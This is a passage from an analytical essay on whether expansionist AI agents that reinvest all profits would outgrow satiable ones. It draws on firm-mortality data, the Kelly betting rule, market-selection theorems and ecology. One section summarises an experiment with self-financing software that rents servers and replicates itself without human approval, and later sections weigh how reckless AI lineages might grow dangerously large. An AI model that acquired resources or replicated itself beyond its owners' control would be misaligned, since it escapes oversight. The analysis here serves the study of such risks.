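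Later studies attribute more of the slowdown in growth to a firm's age. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, found no systematic link in US Census data between a firm's size and its employment growth after controlling for age. The exceptions, according to a footnote, are mainly young and small firms, which fits part of what Evans found. Barba Navaretti, Castellani and Pieri (2013), in *Age and firm growth*, likewise found that young manufacturers in France, Italy and Spain grew faster than old ones between 2001 and 2008. So the evidence that growth slows with age is stronger than the evidence that it slows with size itself. Either way, a start-up's growth of 30% a year is a poor predictor of its growth over the next 27 years.

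Many firms do not last that long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009, counting a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. It estimated their half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to die. A method that ignored companies still alive at the end of the period gave 7.0 years. Three methods that included them gave between 10.5 and 11.9 years, or about a decade. The risk of death was roughly the same at every age. With a half-life of ten years, about 15% of companies would survive the 27 and a half years in the first example, and about one in 47 million would survive 255 years.

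But companies often "died" by merging or being acquired rather than by failing. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. In an acquisition, the buyer takes over the assets, and a company that buys others may well be an expansionist itself.

The effect of a firm's death depends on who gets its assets and what they do with them. In an extreme case, 6.7% of expansionist firms would die each year (a half-life of ten years) and their assets would always pass to satiable owners. If expansionists grew at 12% and satiable owners at 10%, the expansionist share would shrink from the start. If expansionists grew at 30% instead, their share would still rise but level off at about 56%. If the assets passed to other expansionists, these deaths would not slow the rise in the expansionist share at all.

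### Would firms run by AI escape these limits?

An AI manager doesn't have to die, retire or leave the company to a careless heir. Trammell and Patel also think AI agents may find it much easier than people do to commit to a policy, such as saving almost everything for a century. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but under full automation they would be machines that existing owners could buy and pass on. If Trammell and Patel are right, full automation would remove many of the shocks that have broken up fortunes and interrupted compounding in the past.

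The record of listed companies weakens the case that AI-run firms would be immortal. Daepp and colleagues found no sign that a company's risk of disappearing rises steadily with age, so a company that didn't age might still have a half-life of about ten years. Competitors could still buy an AI-run firm or make its product obsolete, and the model running it could become outdated. No AI-run firm has existed long enough to show whether such firms last longer.

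An owner's wealth, however, can outlast any one firm. An owner whose company has slowed down can put the profits into a younger one, as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI. An AI agent that manages a portfolio could do this continually. So the fact that firms die is a better argument against a single company compounding for centuries than against an owner doing so.

### Software that pays for its own copies

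*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a limited experiment with a self-financing program that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and holds its own Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, the program checks how many days of rent it can afford. If its lease is running down, it extends the lease. If it has enough to spare, it rents a second server, installs a copy of itself there and gives the copy 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. A copy that is about to run out of money sends what it has left to the richest copy it can find. The program makes these decisions using fixed rules, without an AI model.

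The experiment simulated the Bitcoin network and the server market on a single computer. In one run, the first server started with €10,000 and had no income. There were 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and all of them had shut down by day 153. Copying only divided the money, which could pay for about 3,060 days of server time however many servers shared it.

In another run, the researchers supplied an income of ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half the payments. They cut off the income when the number of servers reached 60 and restored it when the number fell to 40. Over 510 simulated days, there were 268 births and 190 deaths. Most servers died young, but a few that received above-average income early lived far longer and kept producing copies.

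Each copy also inherited a "caution" setting, with small random changes, that determined how much money it had to keep after reproducing. While income was coming in, the less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster. When it stopped, the more cautious ones died slightly more often. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favored low caution, but their other figures are less clear. By day 450, the most cautious third of the range made up 43% of living servers and the least cautious third 40%, and both shares had grown while the middle third's shrank. The pauses in income were also short, so caution had little chance to improve survival.

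The experiment shows that simple software can carry out the steps of renting, paying and copying without a person approving each one. It does not show that such software can earn enough to cover its costs, because the simulated servers had no paying customers and their storage cost about ten times the commercial rate. People also kept control of the servers. Each server checks for new code every minute and installs whatever it finds, so anyone with access to the code could change how the whole fleet spends its money.

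## Why reckless growth strategies often fail

The calculations so far used constant growth rates. Real returns vary, so an agent that wants to grow has to decide how much of its wealth to risk. An open-ended goal doesn't settle that question, because equally ambitious agents can have very different appetites for risk. Two agents may both want as much money as possible, yet one borrows heavily to buy a single company while the other spreads its savings over a hundred.

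How much risk an agent will take depends on how its utility rises with its wealth. If its utility is simply the number of dollars it holds, it will accept any gamble that raises its average wealth, even one that usually leaves it with nothing. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it still always wants more, but it cares about proportions, so halving its money is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

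### The Kelly rule

Suppose an agent can make the same bet again and again. It wins 60% of the time. When it wins, it gains as much as it staked, and when it loses, it loses the stake. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth each round, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds it will win close to 60% of the time, so the logarithm of its wealth grows by about this much per round:

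g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

Logarithms help because they turn a long product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), or f = 0.2. The *Kelly rule* is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithmic growth of wealth. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, that fraction is 2p − 1.

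The table compares four stakes for an agent that starts with one unit. "Typical" means the agent wins exactly 60 of its 100 rounds.

| Stake | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | ruin | 0 | 83 million |

An agent that stakes 40% slowly loses money, even though every bet is in its favor. One win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 1.4 × 0.6, or 0.84, and winning 60% of the time isn't quite enough to make up for that. The average is still 2,200 because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums.

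An agent that stakes everything survives ten rounds only if it wins all ten, which has a probability of 0.6%. If it does, it holds 1,024 units, so its expected wealth after ten rounds is 6.2 times what it started with. No other stake gives higher expected wealth. An agent that maximizes its expected resources will therefore bet everything every round until it has nothing left, even if it understands the odds perfectly.

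*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives a betting rule for a gambler who gets baseball results early over a private wire that sometimes makes errors. It proves that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler's money can double 0.029 times per game, or about once every 34 games.

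Kelly showed that in an endless game, this gambler will with probability 1 get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. Five years later, Breiman showed that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is best in the long run both for reaching a target in the fewest bets and for having the largest fortune after a given number of bets. So if agents reinvest for long enough, the richest will almost surely be those that act as if their utility were logarithmic, whatever they actually want.

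Kelly also described a case where a gambler has no reason to be cautious. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return, because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's bet. An AI agent with a fixed weekly budget, whose owner collects the profits, is in the same position. Expansionist agents do need to be careful, because they reinvest their profits.

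### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1971, the economist Paul Samuelson agreed that a Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer after a long sequence of bets. But he denied that this makes the Kelly rule best for agents with other utility functions, however long the sequence. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), first published in 1979, he again granted that the Kelly bettor will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

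An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth is right, by its own standard, to take more risk than a Kelly bettor. Its best stake in the 60% bet is 38% of its wealth. Its wealth then typically grows by only 0.1% per round, so it will almost certainly fall far behind the Kelly bettor. But over 100 rounds, the expected square root of its wealth grows 7.1-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under the Kelly rule.

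*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Maya Eden, Larry Samuelson and Jakub Steiner, 2026) explains such choices by showing that, over a long horizon, an agent with a utility function of this family invests like a Kelly bettor who has the odds wrong. The square-root agent knows that its true chance of winning is 60%, but it bets as a Kelly bettor would if the chance were 69%, because nearly all of its expected utility comes from histories in which it wins about 69% of the time. The probability of such histories approaches zero as the horizon grows, so the agent's choices "almost surely disappoint". Agents that are more risk-averse than a Kelly bettor make the opposite adjustment. An agent whose utility is −1 divided by its wealth bets 10% of that wealth, as if the chance of winning were 55%.

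Bounded utility does not guarantee caution either. The earlier agent had a utility of 0.5 with $1 million, 0.9 with $9 million and 0.99 with $99 million. If it could make the 60% bet only once, it would stake all its wealth if it had $100,000, about 20% if it had $1 million, and about 10% if it had $99 million. Samuelson found a similar pattern for long sequences of bets. He showed that when utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the best strategy is usually riskier than Kelly's for a poor agent and safer for a rich one.

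Bettors who follow the Kelly rule can lose most of their wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but defends the rule as a practical tool. He reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the stake, run 1,000 times from a starting wealth of 1,000. Kelly bettors finished with a median of 17,269, and 166 of the 1,000 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest finished with 18. Bettors who staked half as much had a median of 8,043 and a minimum of 145, but only one gained more than a hundredfold.

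A better growth strategy may also take a long time to pull ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that this is so for risky investments, including many business ventures. In the 60% bet, a Kelly bettor needs about 1,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of an agent that stakes only 10%. If each round took a month, that would be more than 80 years. Selection can therefore take only a few rounds to remove agents that bet everything, but generations to separate a good growth strategy from one that is slightly too cautious.

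### Shared and independent risk

The analysis so far applies to one agent at a time, but a group can fare very differently from its members. Suppose 10,000 agents start with one unit each and bet everything for ten rounds, with each agent's bets independent of the others'. About 60 survive with 1,024 units each, and the group's total averages about 62,000 units. If 10,000 Kelly bettors make independent bets instead, their total averages about 14,800 units. The reckless group is about four times as rich, even though more than 99% of its members are broke.

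If all 10,000 reckless agents bet on the same event, they win or lose together. Their average total is still about 62,000 units, but they have a 0.6% chance of holding more than ten million units and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing.

Even the group with independent bets will die out if the survivors keep betting everything. After 18 rounds, about one of the original 10,000 agents is left on average, and it will soon lose too. The group can last if each winner splits its doubled wealth between two agents that make separate bets. The group's wealth then grows by about 20% a round, compared with 4% for the Kelly bettors, and a group that starts with 10,000 members is virtually certain never to die out. Although each agent bets everything it has, the group spreads its wealth over thousands of small bets, as a careful investor would.

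Brennan and Lo (2011) work out the biological version in *The Origin of Behavior*. In their main example, every animal chooses between two actions, and conditions are good 60% of the time. Action A produces three offspring in good conditions and none in bad ones. Action B produces none in good conditions and three in bad ones. Offspring behave like their parents.

If all the animals face the same conditions, a population that always chooses A dies out in the first bad generation. The fastest-growing type chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so some of its members reproduce whatever happens, and it grows by about 53% per generation. To survive, a type needs some members that choose B, even though A's better odds make those animals look irrational.

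If each animal's conditions are instead good or bad independently of the others', no animal needs to choose B. A large population that always chooses A grows by 80% per generation, the highest rate any strategy can achieve. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large as the best population under shared risk. MIT Sloan quotes Ruixun Zhang, who led a later study with Brennan and Lo, on why hedging is worthless here: "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us".

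### Copies of one AI model

A *lineage* is all the AI instances that inherit the same weights, instructions or training recipe. Whether selection favors caution in a lineage depends on whether its members tend to fail together.

Making more copies of a model does not by itself spread risk. If 10,000 copies each run a bakery in a different town, most of the risk is independent, because a broken oven in one town doesn't affect the others. But if they all put their profits into one company's shares, they will all lose money if the price falls. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, because identical models that read the same news will tend to draw the same conclusion. A security flaw in the model, or a developer's decision to withdraw it, could affect every copy on the same day.

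Brennan and Lo also consider a mixture of the two kinds of risk. In large populations the independent part averages out, while the shared part still favors hedging. Even a small shared risk can wipe out a reckless lineage. Suppose the reckless agents divide their winnings as before and make independent bets, but each round has a 1% chance that a common flaw makes them all lose. The lineage then has a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Kelly bettors with the same flaw would lose a fifth of their wealth in such a round but survive.

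A lineage's owner may also want its members to take more risk than their customers want. Someone who owns 10,000 copies working on unrelated projects can lose most of them and still profit if a few succeed spectacularly, as a venture capital fund can with its start-ups. But a customer who has entrusted her savings to one copy could lose them if that copy fails.

### Competing for share

The Kelly rule concerns the amount an agent holds, but some agents may care more about their share of the total. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models two investors, one of whom wants to maximize her expected share of their combined wealth. If her rival follows the Kelly rule, she should follow it too. If he stakes a little more or less, her best response depends on which of them is richer.

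By their formula, an agent's best stake in one round of the 60% bet depends on its share of the wealth. Suppose a small agent has 10% of the wealth, and its rival has 90% and stakes 40% of its holdings. The small agent does best by staking nothing, even though the odds favor the bet. Its share falls to 7.4% if the bet wins but rises to 15.6% if the bet loses, because the rival has shrunk. On average it ends up with 10.7%, compared with 10.4% if it followed the Kelly rule. If instead the agent has 90% and a small rival stakes 40% of its holdings, the agent's best stake is 29%, between Kelly's 20% and the rival's 40%.

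Lo and colleagues also show that if the two investors keep their stakes fixed forever, the one with the higher logarithmic growth rate ends up with almost all the wealth. That investor doesn't have to follow the Kelly rule exactly, but only has to get closer to the rule's growth rate than its rival does. An agent that wants to dominate therefore has reasons to depart from the rule in a short contest, but in a long one it still has to grow at least as fast as its rivals.

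### What selection favors

The economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to investment funds in his blog post *Dreamtime Finance*. He argues that funds roughly following the Kelly rule and reinvesting most of their gains would win an evolutionary competition. He predicts that such funds will eventually dominate financial prices unless the world coordinates to block them. He describes the rule for markets as investing in each asset in proportion to its expected future payout. If you think land will be 30% of the world's wealth in the distant future, you put 30% of your money into land, whatever its price today.

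Hanson thinks a century of large financial markets has been far too short for this to happen. He thinks the main obstacle is that funds cannot or will not keep reinvesting, partly because governments refuse to enforce many very long-term arrangements. He doubts this obstacle will last in a large, decentralized world.

In the comments, Wei Dai questioned whether selection favors creatures that maximize the expected logarithm of their number of descendants. He pointed out that creatures that maximize the expected number itself have the most descendants on average across possible worlds. Nearly all of those descendants live in a few worlds with enormous populations, while the creatures that maximize the logarithm dominate in most worlds. Dai asked why anyone should care more about winning in most worlds than about winning in the few with enormous populations. Hanson agreed that maximizing the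 expected number gives the highest expected returns, but saw little reason to expect that we would ever see selection produce creatures that do so.

Premise 3 is about which agents will probably outgrow the others, so Hanson's standard is the right one for it. That standard counts against any agent that simply maximizes its expected resources. Dai's question matters more for judging the danger. A 0.6% chance that a reckless agent becomes a thousand times larger could be worrying if an agent of that size could do great harm. When many reckless agents make independent bets, it also becomes likely that some will grow that large. Among 10,000 of them, about 60 will do so within ten rounds.

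## What economists have proved about who survives in markets

The Kelly rule specifies how much an agent should bet at fixed odds. In a market, agents trade with each other, so the odds depend on who has the money. Each agent also decides how much to spend instead of investing. Economists have proved several theorems about who ends up with the wealth in such markets.

Most economists who studied survival in markets were testing the *market selection hypothesis*, the claim that competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profits and investors who forecast badly. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the hypothesis to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian argued in 1950 that the market selects firms that make profits, whatever reasoning or motive led to their success. They need only do better than their actual competitors, because "the award goes to the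 relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses that happen to act like profit maximizers will prosper and gain the resources to expand, while others will lose resources without outside support.

Neither argument depends on what the firm wants, and nor does the argument about expansionist agents. But Alchian and Friedman made their case without formal models, and economists who later modeled it found that it holds only under certain conditions.

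### Saving and accuracy

Blume and Easley proved the first important theorem in 1992 and describe it in their survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008). Suppose that each year either event A or event B happens. Traders can buy two "Arrow securities", one that pays one dollar if A happens and one that pays one dollar if B happens. Each trader saves a fixed fraction of its wealth, spends the rest, and divides its savings between the two securities according to a fixed rule.

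The theorem shows that if one trader saves at the highest rate and divides its savings according to the true probabilities, it ends up with all the wealth. If outcome A has a 60% chance and outcome B has a 40% chance, this trader puts 60% of its savings on A and 40% on B. At even odds, that has the same effect as betting 20% on A and holding the rest, which is the bet given by the Kelly rule.

A trader can be better at one of these things and worse at the other, so the theory combines them in a *survival index*:

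index = ln(saving rate) − I

I = 0.6 × ln(0.6/p) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − p))

p is the fraction of its savings that the trader puts on A. The penalty, I, is zero when p is 60% and grows as p moves away from 60%. The trader with the highest index wins.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of occurring and two traders each save 95% of their wealth every year. The first puts 60% of its savings on A, and the second puts 70%. The second trader's index is lower by 0.023, so its wealth relative to the first trader's typically halves about every 31 years. It could make up for its mistake by saving more than 97.2%. An expansionist that saved everything could put 74% on A and still take over.

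This supports premise 3 in one respect, because a high saving rate is an advantage that can outweigh bad judgment. (The saving rate here is a fraction of all the trader's wealth, whereas the reinvestment rate is a fraction of its gains.) The theorem also shows that a trader who is rational in the economists' sense can lose its wealth to one with a cruder rule, if the rational trader's tastes lead it to a portfolio that grows more slowly.

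Blume and Easley find that in any finite population, overconfident traders' combined share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. They were replying to DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could prosper as a group because a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders. The reckless lineage described earlier lasted only because its winners kept dividing their money among new agents that made separate bets.

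### Traders who choose how much to save

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) studied traders who choose their own saving and investments to maximize their expected utility over an endless future. Their results require that total output never rise above some ceiling and that traders have *complete markets*, in which they can buy or sell a claim on every possible event at every future date. For example, a farmer could buy a claim that pays only if it rains on a particular day in 2050.

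Under these conditions, whether a trader survives depends on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs. The survival index has the same form as before, except that the trader's discount factor (the weight it gives to satisfaction next year relative to now) replaces the saving rate. If a trader has a lower index than another trader, its consumption falls toward zero.

The proof uses *marginal utility*, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, which falls as a trader consumes more. Each trader buys claims until the last dollar it spends on any of them brings the same expected utility. For any two traders, this leads to the condition

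u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = k × (β₂/β₁)^t × (P₂/P₁)

The left side is the ratio of their marginal utilities in year t. On the right, β₁ and β₂ are their discount factors, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they gave in advance to the events that have happened, and k is a constant that depends on their starting wealth.

Suppose the traders have the same beliefs, but the first has a discount factor of 0.95 and the second 0.96. The right-hand side then grows by about 1% a year. The second trader cannot consume more than the economy produces, so its marginal utility cannot fall below a certain level. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if its consumption approaches zero. If the first trader is instead less accurate, its consumption also approaches zero, because P₂/P₁ grows when the second trader keeps giving higher probabilities to what actually happens.

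The argument hardly depends on the shape of the utility functions, so attitude to risk does not matter, even though an agent's wealth grows more slowly if it takes more or less risk than the Kelly rule recommends. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo 2017) attributes the difference to saving. Agents in the earlier betting examples reinvested everything. Here, for the usual family of utility functions, a trader whose attitude to risk gives it a slower-growing portfolio also saves more, which exactly offsets the slower growth.

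### Bounded utility and satiation

The condition on marginal utilities also applies to agents with limited goals. Suppose two agents have the same patience and beliefs, so the ratio of their marginal utilities never changes. One has logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. The other has utility −1/(2c²), which rises toward zero but never reaches it as its consumption c grows. Their *coefficients of relative risk aversion* are 1 and 3, respectively. A coefficient of 3 means that consuming 1% more lowers marginal utility by about 3%.

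If total output is constant, each agent's consumption also stays constant, and bounded utility is not a disadvantage. The first agent's marginal utility is proportional to 1/c and the second's to 1/c³, so in a growing economy the ratio of their marginal utilities stays the same only if the first agent's consumption rises with the cube of the second's. If the economy grows 3% a year, then in the long run the first agent's consumption grows about 3% a year and the second's about 1%.

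The second agent chooses this path. Extra consumption quickly becomes less useful to it as it gets richer, so it prefers to consume more now, while it is poorer. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk. "Risk aversion" is a misleading name for the coefficient here, because it matters by determining how willing an agent is to postpone consumption.

A satiable agent, which might want 60 units a year and no more, is a more extreme case. If its utility falls with the square of any shortfall, its marginal utility is proportional to the shortfall. As the other agent grows richer, that agent's marginal utility falls toward zero, so the satiable agent's shortfall must also shrink to zero.

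The table shows both cases. Each agent shares an economy with an agent that has logarithmic utility, and the two start with 50 units each.

| Year | Total output | Consumption with bounded utility (share) | Satiable agent's consumption (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| 50 | 438 | 95 (22%) | 59 (13%) |
| 100 | 1,922 | 164 (8.5%) | 60 (3.1%) |
| 200 | 36,936 | 450 (1.2%) | 60 (0.16%) |

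The agent with bounded utility consumes nine times as much after 200 years, and the satiable agent gets everything it wants, though both lose almost all of their share. Whether they "survive" depends on which economists' definition is used. Blume and Easley say that a trader vanishes when its consumption falls to zero, so both survive. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, call an agent extinct when its share of total consumption falls to zero, so both become extinct. The two definitions agree in an economy with constant output, but in a growing one, an agent proved extinct under the second definition may still be perfectly satisfied.

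These results support the conclusion that expansionists come to hold most resources, as long as the economy keeps growing. But the satiable agent in the model is never in danger, so the results don't support the claim that satiable agents must seek power to protect themselves.

### The effect of growth, and the speed of selection

In a growing economy, the survival index needs another term. For agents with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, in an economy growing at rate g, it becomes

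index = ln(discount factor) − I − γ × g

At 3% growth, each additional point of risk aversion lowers the index by 0.03. With one bet a year, believing that A has a 70% chance when the truth is 60% lowers it by only 0.023. So an agent with this false belief and a risk aversion of 1 will end up with nearly the whole economy if its competitor knows the truth but has a risk aversion of 2.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, derives an index from the same three characteristics in a model where some investors are wrong about how fast the economy grows. He finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate the market, although its beliefs stay far from the truth. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs eventually lose, but the process is "excessively slow" in his calibrations.

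The index shows why selection can be slow. The penalty for a false belief is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so small errors have little effect. If the chance of A is 60% and a trader thinks it is 62%, the trader's wealth relative to an accurate trader's takes about 820 bets to fall by half. At one bet a year, that is longer than most institutions have existed. An agent that made a thousand independent bets a year would fall behind by the same amount in about ten months, so selection among automated traders could be much faster than among people who save for retirement.

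Growth can also protect agents that forecast badly. Kogan and colleagues prove that the market selects for accurate beliefs if either total output or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. If neither has a limit, selection can fail. Suppose two agents have the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−c), where c is consumption, so their relative risk aversion rises without limit as they consume more. One thinks the chance of A is 70%, and the other knows it is 60%. If they start with equal consumption, after 200 annual bets the accurate agent consumes on average only about 4.5 units a year more than the other. An economy that started at 10 units a year and grew 3% annually would by then produce almost 3,700, so their shares would be nearly equal. Because both are so rich, a large percentage difference in marginal utility corresponds to a small percentage difference in consumption.

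### Firms that pay out their profits

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) proved that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends, discounting later ones, will almost surely fail, whereas some other policies give it a chance of lasting forever. Blume and Easley explain that the best policy for the owners limits the cash they leave in the firm. Once the firm reaches that limit, it pays out any further profit, and eventually a run of losses uses up its cash.

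Suppose a firm gains one unit of cash in 60% of months, loses one in the other 40%, and fails when it has none left. If it starts with 10 units and pays out everything above 10, it is certain to fail eventually, after about 67 years on average. If it never pays anything out, it has a 98% chance of lasting forever.

Paying dividends makes sense for a firm's owners, who want money they can spend and, beyond a certain point, gain more from a dividend today than from making the firm a little safer. But if firms' policies differ enough, almost all the firms that survive for a very long time will be ones that did not maximize their owners' dividends. This result supports premise 3 better than most of the theorems about traders do, because a firm that retains its profits gains safety as well as growth.

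It also shows a weakness of satiable agents. A hospital agent that never keeps more than a fixed reserve is like the firm that pays out, and if it can lose money in any month, it will eventually run out. A larger reserve greatly delays this. If the firm in the example kept 20 units instead of 10, it would last more than 4,000 years on average. The example therefore gives a satiable agent a reason to build a generous reserve, but not to grow without limit.

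### When efficient firms lose

A firm's profits depend on what other firms are doing, and this can prevent the best firms from winning. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models an economy where firms can finance production only from retained earnings. To compare two owners, multiply each owner's discount factor (a measure of patience) by one plus their return on investment. An owner whose result is consistently lower than another's disappears. An owner with a discount factor of 0.96 and a return of 5% therefore beats one with a discount factor of 0.93 and a return of 8%, because 0.96 × 1.05 is greater than 0.93 × 1.08. If all owners are equally patient, firms that consistently earn less than a profit-maximizing competitor disappear.

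Even so, an inefficient industry can survive. In one example, four firms use the same input to make two goods:

| Firm | First good per unit of input | Second good per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 together can make more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 from the same input, so efficient production needs only firms 1 and 2. But suppose customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When the first good is scarce, its price rises sharply, and firm 1 reinvests its large profit. The next year there is too much of the first good, so its price falls sharply and firm 1 loses most of what it gained. Firm 2 goes through the same cycle in the opposite years.

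These swings hurt a firm for the same reason that betting too much did. A 50% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves the firm 10% smaller. Firms 3 and 4 make a more even mix of goods, so price changes hurt them less. When customers are inflexible enough, both efficient firms disappear and only the inefficient ones remain. A newcomer that enters an industry of firms 3 and 4 with firm 1's technology can lose all its money, even if it starts with a third of the industry's capital.

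If firms 1 and 2 merged, they would drive out the other two, because a single owner would divide their capital sensibly. This could matter if one company ran agents in many industries. But its advantage would come from coordination, whether or not its goal was open-ended.

Outside investors could in principle solve the problem by moving money to wherever it earned most. Blume and Easley show that this works if all investors have correct expectations. Investors with incorrect expectations may keep inefficient firms alive, and in some cases their own wealth grows.

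### When traders cannot make every bet

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists incomplete markets among the main reasons the market selection hypothesis can fail. In an example from the 2008 survey, two traders start with equal wealth and can invest in only one asset. Its value doubles every period, but the second trader always expects it to triple. This makes saving look more attractive, so the second trader saves more. By the tenth period, the accurate trader has 2.5% of their combined wealth.

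The accurate trader would like to bet that the asset will only double, but no such bet is available. If markets were complete, the trader could make that bet, and its winnings would ruin the optimist. An agent that reinvests everything because it overestimates its prospects can therefore outgrow a more realistic one, as long as nobody can profit from its mistake.

Even in complete markets, the agent with the most accurate beliefs does not always win. The usual utility functions use one number for both dislike of risk and reluctance to postpone consumption. *Recursive preferences* use a separate number for each, so saving no longer has to cancel the effect of a slower-growing portfolio. Jaroslav Borovička (2015) and Dindo both find that, with these preferences, agents with different beliefs can survive together indefinitely. In some of Dindo's cases the most accurate agent disappears, and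 in others whether it wins or disappears depends on chance.

An inaccurate agent can do well here because its excessive optimism may offset its excessive caution. In the earlier 60% bet, an agent whose utility is −1 divided by its wealth stakes only 10% if it knows the true odds. If it mistakenly thinks the chance of winning is 69%, it stakes 20%, which is the Kelly stake. Its investments then grow faster than those of an agent with the same tastes that knows the true odds.

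Agents can coexist if each does better when the other is rich. A rich agent pushes prices toward its own beliefs, and the other can profit if those prices are wrong. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016), in *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, find the same pattern among agents that each keep a fixed fraction of their wealth in each asset and save at the same rate, but disagree about future dividends. They typically coexist when the truth lies between their beliefs, and this can happen whether or not markets are complete.

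### Which assumptions would AI agents meet?

Some AI agents would resemble the traders in the 1992 theorem more than those in the later theorems. An agent prompted to reinvest all profits follows a fixed rule instead of weighing consumption now against consumption later, and under fixed rules a higher saving rate is a direct advantage. If many agents ran on the same model, their forecasts would also tend to be similar, so differences in saving would have more effect on the outcome.

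Complete markets are less plausible, because it would be difficult to insure an agent against its developer withdrawing the model, or against a court decision that nobody had imagined. AI agents might still trade claims on many more events than people do, if negotiating takes them much less effort.

The theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley also assume that traders correctly foresee the price that would follow each event, even though they disagree about how likely the events are. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2014) drops this assumption and lets investments depend on current and past prices. The market may then have no overall winner, or the winner may depend on where prices started. Traders who react strongly to past prices can also keep the market from settling down. Perfect foresight seems unlikely for AI agents, because they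 would have to predict the behavior of other AI agents that might be changing as quickly as they are.

The models also assume that every trader is too small to influence prices, even when they predict that one trader will own almost everything. An agent with 99% of the wealth could move prices, for example by buying up a vital input or selling at a loss until a competitor failed. The theorems don't cover how smaller agents would fare then.

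Secure property may be the most important assumption for a satiable agent. A complete market can be thought of as one where everybody signs contracts for all future dates at the beginning and then keeps to them. In year 200 of the earlier example, the satiable agent still receives its 60 units, although the other agent consumes about 600 times as much. It does so without an army or political influence, because nobody in the model can steal, break a contract or change the law.

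## Whether satiable and expansionist agents can coexist

Most AI agents would not have contracts like the satiable agent's in that example. They would have to keep winning customers and paying for computers, and an expansionist might compete with them for both. Ecologists have studied similar competition for resources among plants and animals for almost a century.

*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiments of the biologist Georgy Gause with popularizing the *competitive exclusion principle*. According to this principle, species can coexist only if they differ in their needs or their *niches*, the conditions they live in and the resources they live on.

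### Growing when rare

The usual test for coexistence is whether each type can grow when it is rare and the other is common. In a town with fifty bakeries and no pharmacy, the first pharmacy will do well, and so would the first bakery in a town with fifty pharmacies. Neither trade takes over, because a bakery loses more customers to another bakery than to a pharmacy. *Permanence via invasion graphs* explains that when there are only two competitors, they coexist if each can grow from rarity while the other is at its usual level. Traders with different beliefs can share a market for the same reason.

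The Lotka–Volterra equations turn this into arithmetic. Let S be the resources that satiable agents hold as a group, and E the resources that expansionists hold. The group of satiable agents can grow even though each member has a limit, because customers can deploy more of them. Let r_S and r_E be the rates at which the groups would grow if they had unlimited room. Then:

growth rate of S = r_S × [1 − (S + 0.5E)/100]

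growth rate of E = r_E × [1 − (E + 0.5S)/150]

The satiable group has a capacity of 100 and the expansionist group 150, which are the levels they would reach on their own. The satiable group's capacity is lower here, perhaps because its members leave some opportunities unused. The 0.5 means that each unit of one group uses up half a unit of the other group's capacity.

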